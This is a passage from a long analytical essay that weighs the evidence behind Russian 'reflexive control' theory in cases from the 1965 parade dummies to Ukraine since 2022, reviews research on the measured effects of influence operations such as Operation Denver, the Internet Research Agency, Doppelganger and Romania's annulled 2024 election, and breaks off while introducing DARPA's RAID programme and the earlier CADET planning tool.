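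A parade in May 1965 shows how unpredictable the results were. One of the missiles was the GR-1, a project the Soviet Union had already abandoned. Soviet commentary called it a launch vehicle, but US analysts took it for a real intercontinental missile and designated it SS-X-10. The parade also included a prototype of the RT-2, a solid-fuel missile still under development. US radar had detected no test flights of such a missile, and according to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet rocketry, some Western analysts suspected a hoax. The RT-2 was real, however, and flew successfully in February 1966.

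The Independent's *Moscow paraded dummy missiles* (1998) relays a claim from the Russian magazine *Vlast* that the GR-1 prompted the United States to build a missile defence system worth billions of dollars. A man who co-wrote the *Vlast* article had worked on a support system that kept a dummy from bouncing on the paving of Red Square. That work gave him first-hand knowledge of the fake, but not of decisions in Washington. The United States had been developing missile defences since the 1950s, and when it announced a deployment in 1967, it gave a possible Chinese attack as the main reason.

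It is also unclear what decision the Soviet side wanted. If the aim was to make the United States waste money, a needless American defence system was a success. If the aim was to look too strong to attack, at a time when the Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States, it had no interest in provoking an American build-up.

That problem was obvious in an earlier case that David documents. In 1955, up to ten of the new Bison heavy bombers flew together in rehearsals for the May Day parade. The US Air Force had expected 50 in service by mid-1957, but now forecast that Soviet factories would produce 247 by the end of that year. The "bomber gap" became a public controversy, and the United States built more bombers of its own. The display had reached American decision-makers and probably influenced them, but a weaker power would hardly have wanted that result. U-2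 reconnaissance flights in 1956 and 1957 then proved that the Soviet fleet was much smaller, the kind of exposure Ionov later warned about.

### The Moscow siege and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Thomas's most detailed Russian case comes from October 1993, when members of parliament who opposed President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building in Moscow. During a large demonstration in their support, the police let the crowd overrun one of their communications posts. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation on an unused frequency, in which two senior Interior Ministry officers discussed storming the building. One officer repeatedly told the other to get "the Chechen", meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov, and to kill him if necessary. Within minutes Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi appeared on the balcony and sent the crowd to seize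 the Ostankino television centre, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

All of this rests on what one Interior Ministry lieutenant told Thomas in 1994. Even if the broadcast took place, the story doesn't establish that Khasbulatov and Rutskoi heard it, or heard about it, before they spoke. They had another reason to act, since the crowd had just broken through police lines and its leaders may have thought they were winning.

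The outcome doesn't match the stated plan either. According to Thomas, the aim was to get the parliamentarians and their supporters out of the building. The crowd left for Ostankino, but the leaders stayed until the army shelled the building the next day. The operation counts as a success only if the planners really wanted a pretext for force, and no evidence dated before the event shows that they did.

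Thomas reports that some Russians consider the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned shield against ballistic missiles that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, a classic American use of reflexive control against the Soviet Union. They argue that the Soviet Union exhausted its economy trying to keep up with real or claimed American achievements. Some of them wondered whether American talk of information warfare was another attempt to make Russia spend heavily on technology beyond its reach.

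There is some evidence of an intention to deceive. *Star Wars 'fake' fooled the world* (Reeves, 1993) relayed a *New York Times* report in which four unnamed former officials said that the programme had rigged an important test and falsified data, and that this had helped persuade the Kremlin to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures. The US Congress's auditors investigated in 1994 and found that a plan to deceive Soviet observers had existed but had not affected the successful 1984 interception.

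A plan to fake a test result is still very different from a plan to bankrupt a rival. The Soviet economy was already stagnating in 1983 after decades of heavy military spending, so it is hard to attribute its exhaustion to the American programme. Interpreting the programme as a plan to bankrupt the Soviet Union also appealed to Russian officers because it let them explain a long economic failure as a clever enemy operation.

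### The Sarajevo market

Thomas opens his 2004 article with another case in which Russians were not the senders. On 28 August 1995 a mortar shell killed dozens of people at the Markale market in Sarajevo, which Bosnian Serb forces were besieging. News reports blamed the Serbs within minutes, and NATO began bombing them two days later. Colonel Andrei Demurenko, the Russian chief of staff of the UN's Sarajevo sector, disputed that account after an analysis of the crater. He did not rule out that Serb forces were responsible, but he considered the incident an excellent example of reflexive control, in which someone had made the attack look a certain way to confuse decision-makers.

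The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not accept Demurenko's conclusion. He testified for the defence in the trial of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo, but the trial chamber found in its 2007 judgment that the shell came from territory the corps held. The trial judgments against Radovan Karadžić in 2016 and Ratko Mladić in 2017 also attributed the shell to the Serb side.

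Thomas wrote before these judgments, which remove the basis for the example. According to the tribunal's findings, NATO acted on a correct belief about who had fired, and no one had given it false grounds. Demurenko's version was weak even without those findings, because he identified neither a sender nor a plan. The case shows how easily people can allege reflexive control, since anyone who suspects manipulation can treat the obvious explanation as part of the deception.

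### Crimea in 2014

Western analysts cite Russia's seizure of Crimea more than any other case. In *Russia's Renewed Military Thinking*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, Kasapoglu (2015) argues that reflexive control kept Kyiv and the West from understanding Russia's intentions in time. The main evidence is a snap exercise from 26 February to 7 March 2014, which Russian sources say involved about 150,000 troops and 880 tanks. While Russian soldiers without insignia took over Crimea, this force near Ukraine's borders pinned down Ukrainian units and drew others to the east. Fewer than 10,000 Russian assault troops faced about 16,000 Ukrainian military personnel on the peninsula, and the Ukrainian bases there surrendered within three weeks.

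The exercise plausibly had the purpose Kasapoglu gives it. Ukraine's leaders could hardly have missed the exercise, and they did fear a wider invasion. But they also knew how weak their army was. According to minutes that Kyiv released two years later, the acting defence minister told the country's security council on 28 February that the army could assemble only about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers. A government in that position might have decided not to fight for Crimea even without an exercise on its border.

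The troops near the border were also real and could have invaded. Moscow lied about its intentions, but Kyiv's fear was a reasonable response to an accurate picture of Russian strength. Ionov called this "pressure", and older theories of coercion explain it just as well as reflexive control does.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* argues that Russia's techniques aimed to keep Western leaders out of the conflict, which most of them wanted to avoid anyway, and would have failed against leaders determined to stop Russia. The institute treats this as reflexive control that exploited an existing disposition, much as the theory recommends. But if Western leaders would have stayed out in any case, Russian messages gave them reasons to feel comfortable with the decision but did not cause it.

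### Ukraine since 2022

de Kievit, a Dutch marine officer, applied Komov's list to Russia's full-scale invasion in a 2023 article based on a bachelor thesis. Russia twice described its build-up around Ukraine in 2021 as an exercise, and it left heavy equipment behind when it announced that the troops were going home. In early 2022 it sent loaded landing ships from the Baltic to the Black Sea through waters that NATO could easily watch. De Kievit reads these moves as pacification and distraction that fixed Ukrainian attention on the Donbas, the eastern region where fighting had gone on since 2014. Ukraine's best units were indeed near the Donbas when Russia attacked, and Russian troops around Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one.

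After eight years of war in the Donbas, however, Ukraine had reason to keep its best units there without Russian prompting. Russia also failed to take Kyiv. De Kievit concludes that reflexive control was very successful in 2014 but mostly failed in 2022, when Ukrainians neither welcomed the invaders nor turned on their government.

Russia's preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine suggest that it misjudged how Ukrainians would respond. Riot police travelled with front-line units, apparently to control crowds in a captured capital, and the supply columns were not ready for a long war. In Lefebvre's terms, Russia's picture of what Ukrainians believed was wrong, so the grounds it supplied to influence their decisions had little effect.

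Russia's nuclear threats had a clearer purpose. On the day of the invasion Vladimir Putin warned outsiders that interference would bring consequences unlike any in their history, and three days later he ordered a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces. Western leaders took the danger seriously and refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone. President Joe Biden said openly that he wanted to avoid a third world war. But they kept sending arms, including rocket artillery in 2022, tanks in 2023 and F-16 fighters in 2024. On 19 November 2024 Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine that widened the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and Ukraine fired American long-range missiles into Russia the same day.

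If Russia wanted its threats to make the West leave Ukraine without help, they failed. They may have delayed particular weapons, but so did low stocks, training times and disagreements among allies. Russia's arsenal would also have made Western leaders cautious even if Putin had said nothing about it. An analyst can still call the threats a success by deciding afterwards that Russia's aim was delay, so analysts need to specify which decision Russia wanted before they judge the outcome.

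Ukraine may have misled its opponent more skilfully than Russia did in 2022. Its officials spent that summer announcing an offensive towards Kherson in the south, and Russia moved units there from other parts of the front, including the Kharkiv region in the north-east. Ukrainian troops attacked in the south on 29 August. On 6 September they also attacked the thinned Russian lines near Kharkiv, and within about a week they had retaken most of the occupied part of that region. Taras Berezovets, a press officer for a Ukrainian special forces brigade, said that month that the talk of a southern offensive had been a big disinformation operation.

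Berezovets had an interest in saying so. The southern offensive was real, and Ukraine fought hard there and retook the city of Kherson in November. Its commanders may have planned the Kharkiv attack around the Russian move, or they may have seen a gap and used it. The Russian command certainly knew about the southern threat and had good reason to respond, because its troops at Kherson had a river behind them and Ukrainian rockets were hitting the bridges. The episode fits Karankevich's point that true information can serve reflexive control, but only an early Ukrainian plan could show that it did.

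### Is it doctrine in use?

The argument that reflexive control is a working part of Russian strategy rests mainly on Russian military writing. Thomas cites a three-volume collection of military definitions from 2018, with entries on reflexive control that first appeared between 2011 and 2014. One entry defines an "information packet" as a specific reflexive control technique, such as transmitting a false picture of the situation or forming a stereotype. In the doctoral thesis *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought*, Yüksel (2023) counts reflexive control among five fundamental concepts in the period from 1990 to 2010. Klarić and Mandić, in *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*, see no significant change in the idea in modern Russian military thought. Kasapoglu goes further and calls reflexive control a vital component of Russia's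 strategy.

Russian military writing on reflexive control is good evidence that officers take the idea seriously, but weaker evidence that headquarters use it. Yüksel's chapter examines 43 articles from *Military Thought*, selected because they discuss or use the concepts under study, so it can't show how prominent those concepts are in Russian planning. The 2011 Defence Ministry document on information war, which Thomas treats as official confirmation, never uses the term "reflexive control". Thomas calls the reference somewhat hidden and says readers had to know what they were looking for. He also concedes that Russia doesn't use reflexive control constantly and everywhere.

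Hindsight is another problem. V. L. Makhnin's article about military art in general came out in the first issue of *Military Thought* for 2013, months before the protests in Kyiv began, yet Thomas presents it as a comment on the conflict in Ukraine. Thomas links its passage about strangling an enemy in a "friendly" embrace to truce talks between Putin and the Ukrainian president.

De Kievit's method can lead to the same mistake. He starts with Komov's eleven techniques, adds a twelfth called disruption, and looks for Russian actions that match. Almost every action fits one of them, even the destruction of Mariupol, which he classes as provocation because it might have frightened other cities into surrender. He sees a possible effect of this technique in Ukraine's withdrawal from Sievierodonetsk a week after it refused an ultimatum there, but a nearly surrounded garrison has simpler reasons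 to withdraw. His scheme also counts a cyberattack that wipes computers as reflexive control, though such an attack damages the target's ability to decide without giving it grounds for any decision.

Saíz Lasheras cites Konyshev and Parfenov, among others, as denying that Russia used reflexive control in Crimea at all. He also reports that critics in Russia find the theory too abstract for practical use and consider any model of an opponent's intentions subjective guesswork. Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer (2018) accept the concept in *Russian reflexive control*, a study for Canada's defence research agency, but say that many activities only look like it, that parts of it are hard to separate from ordinary deception, and that observers easily overestimate its success. They also found it fragile once a target knows what to look for, and advised Canada's forces against most uses of it.

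Saíz Lasheras is polemical, and his article describes the 2014 change of government in Kyiv as a coup, so his view of events in Ukraine needs particular care. But he is right that the field uses labels loosely. Kasapoglu's paper, for example, relies on a "Gerasimov doctrine", supposedly set out by the chief of the Russian General Staff. Mark Galeotti, the analyst who coined the name, wrote in 2018 that no such doctrine existed. He described Russian political operations as largely opportunistic and sometimes contradictory, with diplomats, spies, businessmen and journalists competing for the Kremlin's favour, which would make long chains of reflexive control hard to run.

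Some defences of the theory would also make it impossible to disprove. Pynnöniemi and Jokela, whom Saíz Lasheras quotes, suggested in 2020 that Russian authors might leave reflexive control out of their debate on hybrid war because the debate is itself a strategic deception. They admitted that this would be difficult to prove. If the term's presence and its absence both count as evidence of use, neither is strong evidence. *Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism* says that claims about Russian strategic influence remain largely "informed speculation" without a credible framework, and turns to reflexive control to provide one, but the theory can help only if it rules some explanations out.

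The supporting sources are also less independent than their number suggests. Kasapoglu and de Kievit both take much of their account of the theory from Thomas's 2004 article. Kasapoglu takes from Chotikul the idea that the theory reflects a totalitarian concern with control and a Marxist-Leninist view of the mind, though Chotikul called her own cultural hypotheses unproven.

Half a century after Lefebvre's first work, the theory of reflexive control probably still had no regular organisation behind it in the Russian military. Perhaps the best evidence is in the Russian articles. In 2015 V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kirishin proposed a dedicated force, with its own staff and equipment, to study opponents and advise commanders on reflexive control. In 2017 Chausov wrote that military institutions should train specialists in reflexive analysis. Officers don't usually argue for something their army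 already has. Individual commanders could still have used reflexive control, but the published accounts of the Russian cases since 1993 cite no order or plan that names the decision the target was supposed to make.

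## What past influence operations did to public opinion

Surveys and experiments can measure how an influence operation changed public opinion, but much of the writing on famous campaigns only counts things like planted articles, fake accounts and views, which doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. In October 2026, DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* still treated whether they did as an unsettled question.

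### The Soviet AIDS rumour

Unlike the Russian military cases since 1993, the Soviet campaign about AIDS has a documented aim. In a September 1985 cable, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told its Bulgarian counterpart that it was running active measures "to create a favorable opinion for us abroad". It wanted foreigners to believe that AIDS came from secret American research on biological weapons. The Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*, which takes its title from the East German code name, calls this cable the "smoking gun" for the start of the campaign. The stated aim was to spread an opinion, not to bring about a particular decision, so the campaign was propaganda rather than reflexive control in the strict sense.

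An earlier attempt began in July 1983, when an Indian newspaper claimed that AIDS came from Fort Detrick, an American military laboratory in Maryland, and that the research would soon move to Pakistan. According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), the article was meant to turn Indians against the United States but did not get the desired reaction, and two years passed before the next attempt.

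The KGB's AIDS disinformation campaign drew on the work of Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Germany who argued that American scientists had built HIV out of two other viruses. Copies of his study circulated at a summit of non-aligned states in Harare in 1986. Many African politicians and journalists welcomed it as an alternative to the theory, later shown to be correct, that the virus had come from Africa. In *Lessons From Operation "Denver," the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, an interview in The MIT Press Reader, the historian Douglas Selvage describes how the story then spread through the press in Africa, India and elsewhere, partly through journalists whom the KGB had not prompted. In 1987 it reached the CBS Evening News in the United States.

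Selvage considers the campaign remarkably effective. Geissler and Sprinkle (2016), in *Disinformation squared*, concluded that the myth was not a success for the Stasi, the East German security service. The story was in print around the world before 1986, the date of the earliest Stasi document they found that mentions it. They found no sign that the Stasi directed Segal, and they caught its officers claiming successes they had not achieved. These findings contradict Selvage less than they seem to, because a rumour can spread widely without a particular agency's help. Selvage himself says that the KGB picked up a suspicion that some gay Americans had already voiced in 1983. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch destroyed about 90% of its files, so historians may never know much more about the Stasi's role.

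Surveys show that many Americans later believed something similar. For *Are HIV/AIDS Conspiracy Beliefs a Barrier to HIV Prevention Among African Americans?* (2005), Bogart and Thorburn telephoned a random sample of 500 African Americans aged 15 to 44. Nearly 27% agreed that "AIDS was produced in a government laboratory", according to RAND's *Conspiracy Beliefs Among African Americans Deter Condom Use* (2005), and about 16% agreed that the government had created it to control the black population. The review *Health conspiracy theories* lists a study in several US cities in which 27.8% of black respondents believed the AIDS origin story in 1999–2000 and 34.1% in 2003.

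None of this shows how many people the KGB persuaded. The researchers had no survey from before 1983 to compare with, and black Americans had another reason to be suspicious. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in black sharecroppers in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became available. The form of the question probably matters too, since it is easier to agree with a statement than to volunteer it. *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto* reports that when 830 South African teenagers were asked in 2010–2012 where they thought HIV came from, only 2.3% named the US government and 45% were unsure. They were too young to remember the campaign, but they lived on the continent where Segal's study was received most warmly.

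The most serious harm anyone has linked to the rumour came through South Africa's government. Thabo Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, delayed effective treatment for AIDS, which by one estimate Selvage cites contributed to up to 300,000 additional deaths. Selvage says Mbeki and his health minister had come to believe various conspiracy theories from the internet, including the one about Fort Detrick. But that theory can't have been the main reason for the delay, because Mbeki relied chiefly on dissident scientists who doubted that HIV causes AIDS, whereas the Fort Detrick story depends on HIV being the cause.

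### The Internet Research Agency on Twitter

The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans on social media, most famously before the 2016 US presidential election. Two research teams have linked its Twitter posts to the opinions of individual users.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, had surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October and November 2017 for a different purpose. All of them used Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter later gave the researchers its list of 4,256 agency accounts, which let them see who had liked, retweeted or followed one, or had a friend who mentioned one, between the two surveys. They looked for changes in six measures:

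- how warmly people rated the other party
- how they felt about its members as relatives, friends or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their views on ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- how one-sided those accounts were

Contact with the agency had no significant effect on any of them.

The main comparison was between only 44 people who met an agency account for the first time in that month and 1,106 who did not. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could miss most effects that an advertising campaign could realistically have. Bail and colleagues also followed 213 people who had such contact between early 2016 and early 2018 and again found no effect, but for that period they had only one question about ideology. Twitter had also suspended many agency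 accounts in early 2017, before the main surveys began. The amount of contact may be more informative, since agency accounts made up on average 0.1% of the likes, mentions and retweets of people who interacted with them at all.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues studied the 2016 US presidential election. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, asked them afterwards how they had voted, and collected the 1.2 billion posts from accounts those users followed. They could not tell which posts a person read, so "exposure" means that a post could have appeared in the person's feed.

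Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds in the eight months before the election, but exposure was highly concentrated. Just 1% of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 agency posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's feed held none from the agency. Self-described strong Republicans received about nine times as many agency posts as Democrats or independents. Most of the material therefore went to people who already favoured Donald Trump, the candidate it supported.

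Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in issue positions, perceived polarisation or votes. For 17 of 18 attitude measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That is a loose limit, because a large field experiment they cite found that targeted issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. The agency could have been many times as persuasive as those advertisements without Eady and colleagues detecting it.

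The study sets a tighter limit on the effect on votes. Its central estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. So the study could have missed a net switch from Hillary Clinton to Trump by nearly 0.8% of Twitter users. Each switch changes the gap between two candidates by two votes, and about 21% of American adults used Twitter. The largest missed effect would therefore be about a third of a point in the overall margin (0.78 × 2 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33). Clinton needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to win, and Trump carried them by about 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 points. A shift of a third of a point, spread evenly over the country, would have changed the result only in Michigan.

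This calculation leaves out Facebook and Instagram, where the agency was also active, and assumes that Twitter users passed nothing on to other people. The data are also observational. People who follow accounts that share such posts differ from people who don't, and the researchers could adjust for only some of the differences.

Other researchers have looked for effects that these designs could miss. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* compares election odds across days instead of comparing people, because the agency's staff posted less on Russian holidays. This avoids the problem of who chose to follow whom, but an election campaign contains few Russian holidays, and a candidate's odds also respond to all the other news. The paper also cites a working paper in which users contacted by agency bots changed how often they tweeted and in what tone,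 a finding the working paper describes as correlational. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes the more general objection that an average effect near zero can hide real effects on the group a campaign targeted. This is a fair criticism of both Twitter studies. Bail and colleagues checked several subgroups and found no differences, but with 44 people in the treated group they could hardly have found any.

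### Doppelganger's cloned newspapers

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that began in 2022, tried to get past readers' distrust by imitating sources they trusted. Its operators copied the design of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel*, *Bild* and *The Guardian*, put the copies at web addresses that resembled the real ones, and filled them with invented articles against Ukraine and its allies. The Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab exposed the network in September 2022. In Leonenko's terms, the operators forged a source that the target's filter lets through.

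The operators had trouble attracting readers. That month Meta, the owner of Facebook, removed the part of the network on its platforms, which included 1,633 accounts and 703 pages. The operators had spent about $105,000 on advertisements, but only about 4,000 accounts followed any of the pages. The campaign continued after the removal. In January 2025 three research groups, Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics, reported that the firm behind it had since placed more than 8,000 political advertisements on Facebook in the European Union for about $338,000 and had obtained about 123,000 clicks.

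The campaign spent an average of $2.75 per click, and a click only brings someone to the page. Even if every click came from a different person and one reader in twenty changed their mind, the campaign would have persuaded about 6,000 people across several countries. Nobody surveyed the readers, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but it can't exceed the number of people the campaign reached.

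### What open campaigns achieve

These results look less surprising when compared with those of domestic campaigns, which can spend far more, know their audience better and don't have to hide. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In such experiments, a real campaign randomly chooses which voters to write to, phone or visit. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people chose in American general elections was zero. Their guess for television and online advertising was also zero, though they had less evidence for it.

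Critics of older studies had suggested that campaigns seem to have no effect only because opposing campaigns cancel each other out. Random assignment rules this out, since a rival doesn't know which voters were in the experiment and can't target a response at them. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by election day voters have heard the arguments and know each candidate's party, and most vote by party.

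The exceptions fit that explanation. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party label. They also persuaded people months before a general election, but the effect faded before the vote. Some campaigns also succeeded by spending heavily to find voters who would object to an opponent's unusually unpopular positions. A foreign influence operation should therefore have more effect in a referendum, or on an unfamiliar issue, than in the last weeks of a contest between two well-known parties.

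Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then questioned them immediately. The campaign advertisements moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the second effect was not statistically significant. The effects were about the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for people in closely fought states and elsewhere. This is evidence against the idea that small average effects regularly hide large effects on particular groups, at least for the broad groups tested.

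Survey participants who have to watch a whole advertisement also get more exposure to it than most people would in ordinary life. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran advertisements in randomly chosen voting precincts, showing them more than 1.1 million times. The effect on the Democratic share of the vote was again small, and they measured it fairly precisely.

Eady and colleagues suggest that such figures might set an upper limit on what the Russian Twitter campaign could have achieved. That inference is reasonable for votes between Trump and Clinton. It's less clear for subjects people have heard little about, such as where a new disease came from, because they have no party label or familiar argument to lead them to reject a new claim.

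### Broadcasters that people already followed

Studies of radio and television stations with a regular audience have found larger effects. In the border regions of north-eastern Ukraine in 2014, some villages could receive Russian television over the air while others nearby could not, because of terrain and distance from the transmitter. In *AJPS Author Summary*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) describe how they studied the effect on elections, using detailed local results and an original survey. According to the abstract in *Replication Data for "Electoral Effects of Biased Media"*, Russian television substantially increased support for pro-Russian candidates and parties in the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, apparently by changing minds rather than by getting more supporters to vote.

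The effect depended on what viewers thought beforehand. It was largest among people who already leaned towards Russia, while some with strong pro-Western views moved the other way. The Benton Institute's *When does Russian propaganda work — and when does it backfire?* describes the result as increased polarisation. This agrees with Leonenko's idea of the filter. It also shows that a sender broadcasting to a whole population can't keep the message from people it will antagonise. Something similar happened in Croatia, where DellaVigna and colleagues found in 2014 that villages within range of Serbian radio, which was meant for Serbs, voted more for Croatian nationalists.

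During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM called for the killing of Tutsi. Hills block radio signals, so David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) was able to compare villages with good and bad reception. He measured violence by the number of people later prosecuted in each village. He attributed about 10% of participation in the genocide, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. The share was higher for killings by militias, partly because violence in villages with reception spread to neighbouring villages.

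Others doubt that the radio mattered so much. Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted perpetrators, argued in 2007 that most of them joined because local leaders and neighbours recruited them face to face, and that the timing and reach of the broadcasts did not closely match those of the violence. Gordon Danning replied to Yanagizawa-Drott in 2018. He questioned inferring that a programme influenced people from the fact that they could receive it, and argued that researchers should check this inference against qualitative evidence. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate depends on reception being unrelated to anything else that affected the killing, such as how easily militias could reach a village, and statistical controls can only partly ensure that. But even if neighbours did the recruiting, radio could still have had an effect if the recruiters were listening.

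RTLM was a domestic station with powerful backers, in a country where the army and militias were already organising murder, so its effect is a poor guide to what a foreign campaign is likely to achieve. Like Russian television in Ukraine, it had an audience that chose the station and came back to it every day. By contrast, users saw the Internet Research Agency's posts for a few seconds in a crowded feed, and Doppelganger mostly had no audience.

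### Effects that attitude surveys miss

A survey that compares exposed with unexposed people can find an effect only if some people were unexposed. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta. WikiLeaks published the party's emails on 22 July, three days before the Democratic convention, and released Podesta's in instalments from 7 October until the election. Newspapers and television reported on them for weeks. Twitter users who never saw a post from the Internet Research Agency still heard about the emails, so if the coverage reduced Clinton's vote, it did so in both groups that Eady and colleagues compared. They say their results don't cover hacking.

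The effect of the leaks on votes is therefore unknown, and it is hard to separate from the effect of other news about Clinton's own emails in the same weeks. Their effect on certain decisions is easier to see. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who chaired the party, announced her resignation two days after the first release because the emails showed her staff favouring Clinton over Bernie Sanders. The emails were genuine, and editors across the country put them on their front pages, following their usual rule that authentic documents about a candidate are news. This comes closer to reflexive control than anything the agency did on Twitter, because the sender gave true information to a small number of people whose decision rules were publicly known.

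The same method failed in France a year later. Hackers released documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign on 5 May 2017, two days before the presidential run-off. The electoral commission asked the media not to publish the contents, and most French outlets complied during the legally required campaign silence before the vote. Macron won with 66% of the vote.

#### Romania in 2024

The largest effect of an operation can also be the official reaction to it. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had recently been polling in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence files that described payments to influencers and some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. Two days later, just before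 the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

The files likened the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere but offered no public proof that Russia had run it and no estimate of how many votes TikTok had changed. The Romanian outlet Snoop then reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. When Romania repeated the election in May 2025, with Georgescu barred, another far-right candidate, George Simion, won about 41% of the vote in the first round but lost the run-off. Many Romanians evidently wanted a far-right candidate, though anger over the annulment may have increased their number.

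A court cancelled more than nine million votes because of an online campaign whose persuasive effect nobody had measured. The decision may have been legally right, since undeclared spending breaks election law whether or not it sways voters. The annulment thwarted the campaign's organisers if they wanted Georgescu as president, but helped them if they wanted Romanians to distrust their elections. No known document shows that distrust was their aim.

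#### Belief in the operators' power

Suspicion of foreign influence has measurable effects of its own. In survey experiments, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2020) gave Americans descriptions of foreign interference in an election. Respondents lost more faith in democracy when the foreign power had backed the opposing party than when it had backed their own, and even modest interference divided them along party lines. Eady and colleagues therefore suggest that the Russian campaign of 2016 may have had its largest effects "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful".

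Operators have exploited their reputation for influence. Just before the 2018 US congressional elections, a website in the name of the Internet Research Agency claimed that the agency controlled the result. The website cost almost nothing to make and took no persuasive skill, because it relied on readers who already believed the agency was powerful.

An agency's internal claims of success are also weak evidence, even when the documents are secret and authentic, because the people who write them want money or promotion. In September 2024 several European news organisations reported on leaked files from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind much of Doppelganger. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, concluded from the files that the campaign had received its biggest boost from anxious Western coverage, which the firm collected and presented to its government clients as evidence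 of success. The Stasi officers whom Geissler and Sprinkle studied had exaggerated their success in much the same way.

### What the Breakout Scale measures

Investigators who find an operation in progress can't wait for a survey. In 2020, Ben Nimmo, then at the social media analysis firm Graphika, proposed a scale they can apply immediately to what they see online. *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations into six categories by how far their material has spread.

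| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media |
| Five | Amplification by high-profile people, such as celebrities or candidates |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

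The Breakout Scale is useful for deciding which operations deserve attention, and it directs that attention to the journalists and politicians who can carry a false story to a new audience. But Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale does not measure any change in the behaviour of the people targeted. The Internet Research Agency ranks very high because members of Trump's campaign retweeted its accounts and some Americans attended rallies it had announced. Eady and colleagues found no detectable effect of the agency's tweets on votes. Both results can be correct, because the scale measures how far the posts spread and Eady and colleagues studied their effect on the people who received them.

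The upper categories also mix an operation's success with the response to its discovery. The US Justice Department seized 32 of Doppelganger's web domains in September 2024. Read literally, the scale puts the campaign in Category Six because of that policy response, even though it had hardly any readers. Analysts must also decide whether a newspaper that exposes a forgery has amplified it. Other frameworks have not settled such questions either. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several of them and notes that they use different terms for impact, including "effect" and "effectiveness".

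By contrast, the scale can underrate quiet operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works for campaigns that need to go viral but fails for those that don't need a wide audience. An operator who spends a year winning the trust of one online group stays in Category One, even if the group includes a minister's adviser.

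## Modelling the target with language models

About forty years after Lefebvre proposed a machine to simulate the adversary, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to build one. Its Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme began in autumn 2004 and was meant to predict what insurgents would do next in a street battle.

### RAID

An earlier planning tool, CADET, showed that a plan can be convincing without insight into the enemy. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) explains that CADET expanded a commander's sketch of an attack into hundreds of tasks and used stored rules to add likely enemy reactions. Nine officers, grading without knowing who or what had produced the plans, gave CADET's an average of 4.2 out of 10 and those by army staffs 4.4. CADET had no way to represent deception or the enemy's beliefs and emotions,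 and it didn't look ahead at all, although its plans seemed to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead.

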